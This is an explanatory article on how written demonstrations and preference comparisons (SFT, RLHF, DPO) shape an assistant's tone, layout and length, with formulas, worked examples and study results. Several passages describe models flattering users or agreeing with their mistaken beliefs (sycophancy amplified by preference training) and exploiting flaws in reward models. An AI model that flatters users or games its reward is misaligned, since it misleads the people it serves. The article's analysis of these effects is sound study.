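# How written demonstrations and preference comparisons shape an AI assistant's style

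## What are demonstrations and preference comparisons, and what counts as style?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant, and they have relied mainly on two kinds of data to shape how it answers. A demonstration pairs a prompt (whatever the user typed) with a complete example answer for the model to imitate. A preference comparison takes two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better.

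Both kinds of data affect what an assistant tells people and how it writes, including how much it writes, whether it puts advice in bullet points, and how it begins and ends a response.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose a pupil types "How do I make friends at a new school?" The answers below are invented, but the procedure is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure.

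A base model is trained to continue text, so it treats those nine words as the start of a document. Such questions often appear in lists on the web, so the model may well continue with "How do I talk to my new teachers? What if nobody sits with me at lunch?" It could also produce a forum reply or a stranger's story about moving house. In Kahn (2022), *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, says that the base model GPT-3, asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might respond with more requests of the same form, about climate change or the big bang. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completes a sentence about the US president in 2006, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

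Next, a paid writer produces a good answer to the prompt. Ours writes: "Starting somewhere new is hard, and most people feel awkward for the first few weeks. Try joining one club, because seeing the same faces every week makes it easier to talk. Ask a classmate something small, like what the homework was." Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on thousands of these prompt-and-answer pairs by raising the probability of each word of the example answer, given the prompt and the words before it. SFT usually doesn't train the model to predict the prompts themselves. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers excluded the user's words from the training signal so that their model learned to write answers rather than questions. The model tends to pick up whatever most of the writers' answers have in common, such as opening with a line of sympathy.

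The fine-tuned model can now answer the pupil without help, and because it picks its words partly at random, it answers differently each time. One sample is a plain paragraph of three sentences. Another opens warmly, gives five tips as bullet points with the key words in bold, and closes by offering to suggest some conversation starters. A rater, who judges answers but doesn't write them, prefers the second. The label records that choice but not the reason for it. Perhaps the rater liked the layout, the kindness, or just the fourth tip. Meta's raters also marked how strong their preference was, on four steps from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure, which adds some information about the degree of preference but not the reason for it.

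People cannot rate every answer a model will produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in their place. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, and its training pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes new answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for straying too far from the SFT model, which served as the reference model. The penalty limits how much the assistant can exploit flaws in the reward model. Meta also used a simpler variant, which generates several answers, keeps the highest-scoring one, and trains the assistant on it as if it were a demonstration.

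Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, favouring the chosen ones while limiting how far the model departs from a reference model, and it generates no new answers during training (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Preference optimisation is the general name for RLHF, DPO and related methods.

At the end, the pupil gets a reply that might open with "Changing schools can be tough, but you've got this!", continue with a bulleted list with key words in bold, and close with "Would you like some ideas for starting a conversation?"

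Of those features, only the sympathetic opening was already in the writer's answer. The rater's choice rewarded the bullets and the closing offer, but only because the SFT model had produced them. Something earlier (other demonstrations, or web text from the first stage of training) must have made them likely enough to turn up in a sample. Researchers can't tell from a finished reply which data produced a habit. To find out, they have to compare saved copies of a model from different points in training, or change one kind of data and hold the other fixed.

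### Features to count and features to judge

Style, for this purpose, means the measurable features of how an answer is written. Many of them need only a simple program. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used four on a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous models: the answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. They expressed each difference as a proportion, since 20 extra words hardly matter in an answer of 500 and double an answer of 20. The same site later added emoji and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive sentiment, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

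Word frequencies are harder for a reader to notice but just as easy to count. Function words such as "the" and "of" carry little information about an answer's topic, and scholars have long used their frequencies to identify authors. *Creative Priming* (2026) uses these frequencies to detect changes in a language model's style separately from changes in subject.

The most thorough inventory comes from Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Several of their 25 measures concern content, but most concern form: length, paragraphing, headers, lists, emphasis, punctuation, vocabulary, and the templates used to open and close answers. They applied the measures to 18 models, with at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. They scored each measure on a common scale, where 1 means that two different models differ no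 more than repeated answers from a single model, and 0 means that they differ as much as answers picked at random across all prompts and models. Overall similarity of meaning scored 0.905, while closings scored 0.101 and openings 0.115, the lowest of all 25. These models therefore tend to give answers with similar meanings, and their first and last lines are among the features that best distinguish them. This is a good reason to measure openings and closings separately rather than include them in a general score for tone.

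Such counts partly match what readers notice. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and, separately, of form. Ratings of form correlated most strongly with whether both answers used lists (0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less strongly with length (0.41). They had no significant relation to a standard automatic measure of textual similarity, the kind that many studies of sameness among models rely on. Layout is therefore part of perceived style, but correlations of this size leave much of the variation in those ratings unexplained.

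Some other features of style, such as warmth, formality and preachiness, need a human judge or a model standing in for one. In one demonstration printed in *Llama 2*, the prompt asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The written answer declines, says that "intentionally hurting someone's feelings is never acceptable", and recommends constructive feedback that can help the user grow as a person. Most readers would call this a lecture, but a program that counts formatting would find only that it has no headers, bullets or bold text.

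OpenAI tried to record something close to this by having raters tick one box when an answer expressed a moral judgement and another when it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The models differed on inappropriateness, but moral judgements were too rare to show a significant difference. Features that raters must judge are expensive to measure, and rare ones require many answers.

### Where style stops

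The roast request also helps to separate style from values. Whether an assistant agrees to insult a user is a question of values, while how it declines is a question of style. Another writer could have declined with "I'll skip the swearing, but here's a gentler one", or with just "No, sorry", and those answers differ from the printed one mostly in manner. Values and style do overlap, since a lecture expresses a moral view as well as a tone. Studies of values are still useful here when they reveal something about style.

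Ability is harder to separate from style, mainly because of length. A long reply to the pupil may be padded, or it may contain two more good ideas. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses votes on a French site for comparing chatbots, warns that length may reflect real completeness, so a statistical correction for length can remove information about quality along with the bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own correction, which estimates the effect of style on votes alongside the strength of each model. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer both longer and better, and their votes come from ordinary use, not from an experiment. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes further and objects to dismissing RLHF as "just style transfer", arguing that the way a model presents information affects both its capability and its value to users.

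That is a fair warning against treating style as trivial, but the distinction is still useful. We can ask whether two answers with the same advice differ in layout, warmth or length, and what in the training data caused the difference.

### How much of each kind of data

Two companies have published enough detail to compare the volumes of data. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these prompts, and customers supplied the rest. The prompts are somewhat less varied than the total suggests, because OpenAI built several training examples from some of the contractors' instructions.

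The demonstrations were also very short. Those for contractors' prompts averaged 38 tokens (words or parts of words), and half had 18 or fewer. Those for customers' prompts averaged 88. Many would have been too short to fit the greeting, list and closing offer in the reply our pupil received.

To train the reward model, OpenAI used 33,207 prompts, and raters ranked between four and nine answers to each. Ranking saves effort because ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The full set therefore contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties. However, pairs from the same prompt reuse the same answers, so they carry less information than the same number of separate judgements would.

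Llama 2 relied much more on comparisons. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, having found that a modest number of careful ones worked better than millions of examples from outside datasets. It gathered 1,418,091 comparisons of its own, or about 51 for every demonstration, and added public ones. Meta moved its annotation effort towards comparisons partly because a small check of 180 human-written answers found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often just as good.

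Both pipelines are now out of date. In current ones, language models write many of the example answers that other models imitate, and they often judge which of two answers is better. This had already begun in Llama 2, whose smaller versions trained on answers that the largest version had written.

### Whose instructions matter more?

Comparisons outnumber demonstrations, so one would expect them to determine an assistant's style. Meta's paper *Llama 2* supports this. It argues that even skilled writers vary considerably, and a model that imitates them learns their worst answers along with their best, whereas people agree more when they only have to choose between answers. Preference training then removes the poor answers, and can reward writing better than any the writers could have produced. Similarly, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter on the subject says that demonstrations teach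 basic format, while RLHF makes answers warmer and better suited to real conversation.

Volume may be the wrong guide to influence on style, however. A demonstration specifies the whole answer, while a comparison only picks between answers that a model has already written. In OpenAI's case, most of those answers came from models trained on demonstrations, so the people who wrote the demonstrations influenced what the raters saw. Relatively few examples may also be enough to set a style. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on just 1,000 demonstrations, hypothesizing that this kind of training mainly teaches a style or format.

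Companies give both demonstration writers and raters written guidelines on what a good answer looks like. If a few thousand demonstrations do set the style, someone who has read only the writers' guidelines should guess the finished assistant's habits, such as its bullet points, sympathy and short lectures, more accurately than someone who has read only the raters' guidelines.

This is hard to test. OpenAI used one team of about 40 contractors for both the demonstrations and the comparisons, so the same people may have brought the same taste to both. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the researchers also guided the contractors through feedback on particular examples and informal conversation, as well as through guidelines. Feedback and conversation leave much less of a record than guidelines do.

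## How does each kind of data change what a model writes?

SFT pulls the frequency of every habit towards its frequency in the demonstrations. Preference optimisation then starts from the frequencies SFT leaves and multiplies the odds of the habits raters favoured. So a habit that raters only mildly prefer can end up in nearly every answer, but raters can do little to make a habit common if the model almost never shows it.

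### Every word of a demonstration is a target

SFT raises the probability of each word that the writer used. For a prompt x and an example answer made of the words w₁ to wₙ, it does this by minimising a sum called the loss:

loss = −[ log p(w₁ | x) + log p(w₂ | x, w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | x, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) ]

Here p(w₂ | x, w₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second word, given the prompt and the first word. A word with a probability of 100% adds nothing to the loss, one with 50% adds 0.7, and one with 1% adds 4.6, so the least probable words contribute most.

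The writer of the demonstration for the pupil at a new school probably thought about the advice to join a club, but may not have thought about starting with the word "Starting", explaining the advice with "because", or keeping everything in one paragraph. In the loss, "because" is a target in the same way as "club", and so are the commas, the line breaks and the marker that ends the answer. Because that marker is a target, a demonstration also teaches the model when to stop.

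Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, describe this as a weakness of SFT. A demonstration has no reward attached to show which features of the answer matter for the task, so the model has to store the irrelevant details along with the useful ones. They were training models to solve mathematics problems, where a writer's phrasing is irrelevant, but such details make up much of an assistant's style.

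Demonstrations also teach a model what to leave out. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so a demonstration that raises the probability of "Starting" as a first word lowers the probability of "Great" and "Sure". "Great question!" therefore becomes less common even if no writer forbids it.

The loss over a whole set of demonstrations is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a fifth of the writers' answers to some type of prompt open with a compliment, the best-fitting model will open a fifth of its answers to such prompts with one. This training teaches the model how common compliments are, but not whether anyone likes them.

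### Comparisons register only differences

To learn from a comparison, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))) ]

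Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. The second form of the equation contains only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change the chance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) covers the simple case where a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Fitting the reward model then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and rejected answers' features. A feature that both answers share to the same degree has a difference of zero, so it doesn't affect the fit. If both replies to the pupil open with sympathy and list five tips, the rater's choice provides no information about sympathy or lists, however much the rater likes them.

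A pair of answers gives raters' preferences direct bearing on a habit only if one answer has the habit and the other lacks it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) call these mixed pairs in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If a model opens 20% of its answers with a compliment and writes the two answers in each pair independently, 32% of pairs are mixed. At a rate of 1% or 99%, only about 2% are mixed. Raters therefore have less opportunity to discourage a habit that the demonstrations have made almost universal, because they rarely see an answer without it.

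*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) shows both rules in an experiment on one feature of layout, the number of bold sections in an answer. The researchers started with a small Llama model already trained as an assistant. When asked to include bold sections, it produced an average of 5.9 per answer. They then trained it in several ways on 16,384 examples in which they controlled the number of bold sections exactly.

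| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections pulled the model's number of sections down towards three. Preference training that favoured three sections over two raised it to 81, because the comparisons rewarded more sections without setting a target. No answer in that training data had more than three sections, but the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. When both answers had three sections, preference training left the number almost unchanged, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

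The contrast is less clear in one respect, because SFT on nine sections overshot to almost 25. Geng and colleagues also tried several training settings and kept those that did best on a validation set, which may have favoured large effects. Every pair in a given run favoured a change in the same direction, which real raters' choices never do.

Ordinary preference data can lack contrast too. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined the stances that answers take on subjects such as immigration. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers had nearly the same mixture of stances, and training on them barely changed the model's stances. Preference training did change them when the researchers built pairs that deliberately differed in stance. The study concerns values, but for the same reason, preference training should have little effect on a model's tone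 or layout when the chosen and rejected answers share them.

### How far preference optimisation moves a model

RLHF rewards high scores but charges a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the size of that penalty decides how far a habit can spread. Write q(y) for the probability that the reference model gives to an answer y, and p(y) for the probability under the new model. Training then tries to maximise

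average of r(y) − β × average of log[ p(y) / q(y) ]

with both averages taken over answers that the new model writes. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model considered unlikely. The number β (beta) sets the price of moving away.

The best possible p has a simple form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. At the maximum, r(y) − β log[p(y)/q(y)] must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

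p(y) = q(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new model is the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by its score.

With a large β, the exponential is close to 1 for every answer, so the model's probabilities stay close to the reference model's. A small β turns modest differences in score into large differences in probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answers among those the reference model can produce. For any β, an answer with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability, whatever its score.

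For a single habit, it is easier to work with odds, meaning the share of answers that have the habit divided by the share that don't. If answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, and the habit is worth Δ points of reward, then

new odds = old odds × exp( Δ/β )

The old odds come from the SFT model, which is shaped by the base model and the demonstrations. Δ comes from the raters. The engineers who run the training choose β, which the guidelines for writers and raters would not normally mention. Two companies could give their raters identical instructions and receive identical labels, but ship assistants that show the same habit to very different degrees because they chose different values of β.

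DPO uses the same relation in reverse. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward:

r(y) = β log[ p(y) / q(y) ] + β log Z

Z is hard to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between them. Z cancels. What remains is a loss that involves only the model, the reference model, and the chosen and rejected answers:

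DPO loss = −log σ( β log[ p(chosen)/q(chosen) ] − β log[ p(rejected)/q(rejected) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round.

If both answers in a pair begin with "Great question!", the probability of those words appears once in each half of the loss and cancels exactly, so the pair doesn't directly train the model to use that opening more or less. Training on the rest of the answer can still affect the opening indirectly, because the same weights produce both. When the two answers share a habit but express it in different words or places, the cancellation is only approximate.

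### A compliment in one answer out of five

Some invented numbers illustrate how strong the effect can be. An SFT model opens 20% of its answers with a compliment. When two answers differ only in whether they include a compliment, raters choose the one that does 60% of the time.

Odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The starting odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With β = 1, training multiplies them by 1.5 to give 0.375, so the model compliments its users in about 27% of answers. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. That raises the odds to about 14 to 1, so the model compliments its users in 94% of answers.

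The table extends the calculation to all four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one experiment. It also includes a much rarer habit, which the SFT model shows once in a million answers and raters like just as much.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Habit that starts at 20% | Habit that starts at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.08 | 21% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | 1.5 in a million |
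| 0.1 | 58 | 94% | 58 in a million |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% | about 3,300 in a million |

Values of β from different studies are not always comparable. Geng and colleagues used 5 and 10, which look very cautious, but they also divided each answer's log-probability by its length. For a 500-token answer, those settings correspond to roughly 0.01 and 0.02 on this table's scale. This helps explain why the model produced 81 bold sections.

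In the 20% column, a weak preference for compliments leads the assistant to give them 94% of the time, even though raters picked the answer without a compliment in four out of ten mixed pairs. Raters chose between two answers at a time, and none of them judged how often the assistant should give compliments overall.

The rare habit, by contrast, still appears in fewer than one in ten thousand answers at β = 0.1. Raters would have to prefer it about 80% of the time to bring it up to half of all answers, but they would rarely see it. OpenAI's raters ranked fewer than 300,000 answers in total for InstructGPT, so they would most likely never have seen a habit that occurs once in a million answers.

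Shapira and colleagues derive the same pattern in general form. The change in a feature's frequency is proportional to the share of answers that have it multiplied by the share that don't, so it shrinks towards zero when the model almost always or almost never shows the feature. They tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For questions in which the user had stated a wrong belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. These results support the predicted direction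 of the effect for agreement, but don't test whether the formula gets the size right.

### Where real training departs from the formula

The compliment calculation treats one feature in isolation, but real habits occur together. If answers with compliments also tend to be longer, and raters like length, compliments will spread partly because of the extra length. If raters dislike length, compliments can become less common instead. Shapira and colleagues show that the average scores of answers with and without a habit determine whether it spreads or fades only when optimisation is gentle. Under strong optimisation, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate, and a habit can spread even though answers with it score worse on average.

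The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that every choice reflects a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a 2026 survey of preference learning, lists two ways this assumption fails. People's preferences can run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Raters also differ. A 60% preference for compliments could mean that everyone likes them slightly, or that three raters in five love them and the other two can't stand them. Pairwise labels look the same in both cases, so the formula gives 94% at β = 0.1 either way, which is a much worse result when raters are divided because two in five can't stand compliments.

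Most pairs receive only one label, so the 60 to 40 split appears only across many pairs, while any single pair shows a clear winner. As a preference approaches 100%, the difference in reward that explains it grows without limit. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which a reward model's predicted preferences drift towards certainty. A model that fits individual labels this closely will score a mild preference as a strong one, and will multiply the odds by more than 1.5 before β is applied.

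*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, identifies two approximations in RLHF. The first is that scores for single answers can replace choices between pairs. The second is that the reward model can generalise from the answers in its training data to the new ones that the assistant writes, which no rater has seen. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first.

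The formula describes an exact optimum, which training runs rarely reach. A short run may stop well before 94%. A model also cannot adjust each answer separately, because the same weights produce all of them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot reach the ideal distribution for this reason, a small β tends to push it into a narrow range of high-scoring answers. That study considers rewards based on whether an answer is right or wrong, but style may narrow in a similar way.

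RLHF can move a model further than the table suggests because the assistant keeps writing new answers as it changes. If a rare opening appears once and scores well, training makes it slightly more likely, so it appears more often in later samples and is rewarded more often. Best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, shows the limit within one round. The winner can have a rare feature only if at least one of the N answers has it. With 128 answers, a feature found in one in a million answers can therefore appear in at most about one in 7,800 winners.

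Repeated rounds loosen that limit considerably. Developers sometimes use the model from one round of preference optimisation as the reference model for the next, so the penalty starts again from zero. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), k such rounds have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Ten rounds at β = 1 would thus raise compliments to 94%. Even the one-in-a-million habit would reach about 16% after three rounds at β = 0.1, and 92% after four, if the reward model kept giving it the full 0.41-point advantage that the raters' preference implies. Long training can therefore take a model far from its SFT starting point, though rare habits need far more optimisation than common ones to become frequent.

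### Why a few bits can change a lot

A comparison contains very little information. A choice between two answers is worth at most 1 bit, the amount in the toss of a fair coin. Its information about any one habit is usually far smaller. For a habit that raters favour 60 to 40, a mixed pair provides

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

and pairs that aren't mixed provide none.

A 300-word demonstration gives the model more than 300 tokens to predict. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each could provide about 15 bits of information, but the real figure is much lower because the model already expects most of the words. Even InstructGPT's brief demonstrations for contractors' prompts supplied an average of 38 tokens each. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes a similar comparison between supervised training, which provides information in proportion to the number of tokens,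 and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which provides about 1 bit per attempt. At that rate, a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies only 320,000 bits. In RLHF, the reward model can score any number of new answers, but those scores add no information about raters' taste beyond what their labels revealed.

Most of the information in a demonstration concerns its subject, such as clubs and homework in the pupil's case, so demonstrations don't necessarily have hundreds of times more influence on style. A preference for compliments takes much less information to learn, and it recurs from prompt to prompt. About 200 pairs in which only one answer contains a compliment are enough to distinguish a 60 to 40 preference from an even split fairly reliably. If a fifth of answers contain a compliment, getting that many pairs takes about 600 comparisons, and Meta collected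 1.4 million for Llama 2. Once the reward model has learned the preference, a smaller β makes training act on it more strongly, and engineers can make β as small as they like.

Morris and colleagues allowed training to change only 13 numbers in a model with about 7 billion. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Their explanation is that a reward helps separate what matters from what doesn't, because over many attempts the features that help to earn the reward keep occurring with it and everything else averages out.

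*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, develops the same idea. Reinforcement learning supplies few bits of information, but all of them concern the goal, so it can make small, very precise changes to a model. It cannot teach a language from scratch, because that would require far too many bits.

Both sources are about tasks with a correct answer, and the argument is weaker for preference labels. A rater's choice reflects accuracy, length, warmth and passing mood together, so the signal about any one habit is noisy. The idea of distance still applies. Measured by KL divergence, a model that goes from giving compliments in 20% of answers to 94% moves less than 2 bits per answer from its reference model, while making a one-in-a-million habit universal moves it about 20 bits. A demonstration that contains the rare habit can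 cover much of that 20-bit distance, because it supplies words the model would otherwise have to produce by chance.

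## How much style can a thousand demonstrations teach?

A thousand demonstrations can teach a base model an assistant's tone and much of its layout if the demonstrations resemble one another. The evidence is weaker that they can teach it how long an answer should be or when an answer needs a list. Most of the evidence concerns demonstrations used alone, and it doesn't show how much of their influence remains after later preference training.

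The claim goes back to LIMA, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained in 2023. They started with a version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, that had 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They fine-tuned it on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or a reward model. Newer assistants overtook LIMA long ago, but researchers were still arguing in 2026 about what it had shown.

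### How the demonstrations got their style

The researchers wanted varied prompts and uniform answers. They took 400 questions with their answers from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories and poems from a Reddit forum, and 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the last 200 answers themselves.

Web answers don't usually read like an assistant's, so the researchers filtered and edited them. From Stack Exchange, they kept answers between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, excluding any that used "I" or "my" or referred to other answers. They then removed links and images but left lists and code. They changed wikiHow's usual opening from "This article" to "The following answer". They took no answers from Reddit's general question forum, where jokes and sarcasm often get the most votes.

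The researchers tried to keep a single tone in the 200 answers they wrote themselves, and many of these answers acknowledge the question before answering it. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model. The researchers guessed that it helps the model reason its way to an answer, much as the instruction "let's think step-by-step" does.

LIMA's thousand demonstrations contained a lot of text. Going by the average lengths the researchers list, the answers totaled about 685,000 tokens, out of roughly 750,000 for the whole dataset. InstructGPT's demonstrations were far more numerous but totaled only about 555,000 tokens. More than half of LIMA's answer text came from wikiHow, and about a tenth from answers the researchers wrote themselves.

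LIMA wasn't trained on comparisons, but people's choices between answers still partly determined what it imitated. Each Stack Exchange answer in the demonstrations was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10 from the site's users. The stories were among the most upvoted posts. The researchers then chose LIMA's final checkpoint by hand, using 50 further prompts.

One of LIMA's printed answers is to a parent who asks how to help a clever six-year-old daughter make friends, a case close to that of our pupil at a new school. The answer opens with a compliment to the girl and some sympathy ("It can be tough when kids are ahead of their peers"), gives five bulleted ideas and ends with encouragement. One of the researchers' own demonstrations, written for a nervous newcomer to an academic conference, follows the same plan of sympathy, bulleted tips and reassurance. So a model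 can acquire most of the style of our pupil's reply, apart from the closing offer of more help, without training on comparisons. But the researchers chose which answers to print, so this one doesn't show how often LIMA wrote that way.

### What the LIMA experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the stage that produces the base model. Alignment, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, then teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, the base model can already write in many ways, and alignment picks one. If so, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

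In the main test, crowd workers hired online for small tasks compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of five other systems and said which they preferred, if either. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that half were excellent and six failed to do what the prompt asked.

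None of these tests measures style. The researchers didn't count lists, compliments or closing lines in LIMA's answers. They never trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on comparisons, so their results don't show what RLHF would have done to the same model. DaVinci003 had RLHF, but it also had a different base model and different demonstrations. The idea that demonstrations set tone and format rests on roughly this inference: people liked the answers, and a thousand examples are too few to teach much knowledge, so the examples must have taught a way of answering.

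The same gap affects a result about the quantity of data. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing amounts of filtered Stack Exchange data and had ChatGPT grade the helpfulness of its answers from 1 to 6. The average grade stayed about level while the data grew 16-fold. The smallest dataset may already have fixed the style, but a helpfulness grade could stay level for other reasons. The grading instructions also mix style with helpfulness, since they reserve a 6 for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists and give a 5 to an insightful answer with poor organisation. The grade fell by half a point when the researchers dropped their quality and style filters, and some of that fall may be due to worse layout.

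LIMA's original examples included no conversations, and the model trained on them stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers added 30 dialogues and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of turns rated excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. That is a large effect for 30 examples, although holding a conversation is as much an ability as a style.

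The other addition was six examples with a strict structure, such as a product page with fixed sections. Before this addition, the model responded to a request for a coffee-shop marketing plan in five named parts with an executive summary that described a plan. Afterwards it wrote all five parts under the right headings, even though none of the six examples was a marketing plan. This is good evidence that a handful of examples can get a model to use a format it already learned in pretraining, but it is anecdotal because the researchers tried only a few such prompts, printed two, and gave no success rate.

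### Counting style in copies of ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, counted features of style. They fine-tuned base models on ChatGPT's answers, many of them from conversations that users had shared online, and compared the resulting models' answers with ChatGPT's on the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's own answers vary, they also compared them with a second sample of its answers, which gives a rough ceiling on how closely any imitation could match it.

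| Measure | LLaMA before training | Copy, 20 million tokens | Copy, 80 million | Copy, 150 million | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
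| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Tone stopped improving after the smallest dataset, and further data added little to word choice. Matching ChatGPT's use of lists took much more data. But the list score covers only prompts where ChatGPT used a list, so a copy that turned every answer into a list would score 100%. The rise from 50% to 81% could mean that the copies got better at judging when to use a list, or just that they used more lists.

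Even the smallest of these datasets was about 27 times the size of LIMA's, so the table can't show what a thousand examples would do. It does suggest that a model learns some features of style sooner than others, and that a generally confident tone is one of the early ones.

Demonstrations can also pass on habits that preference training may have created. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, while the copies learned only from demonstrations, but their consistency in using lists was within two percentage points of ChatGPT's.

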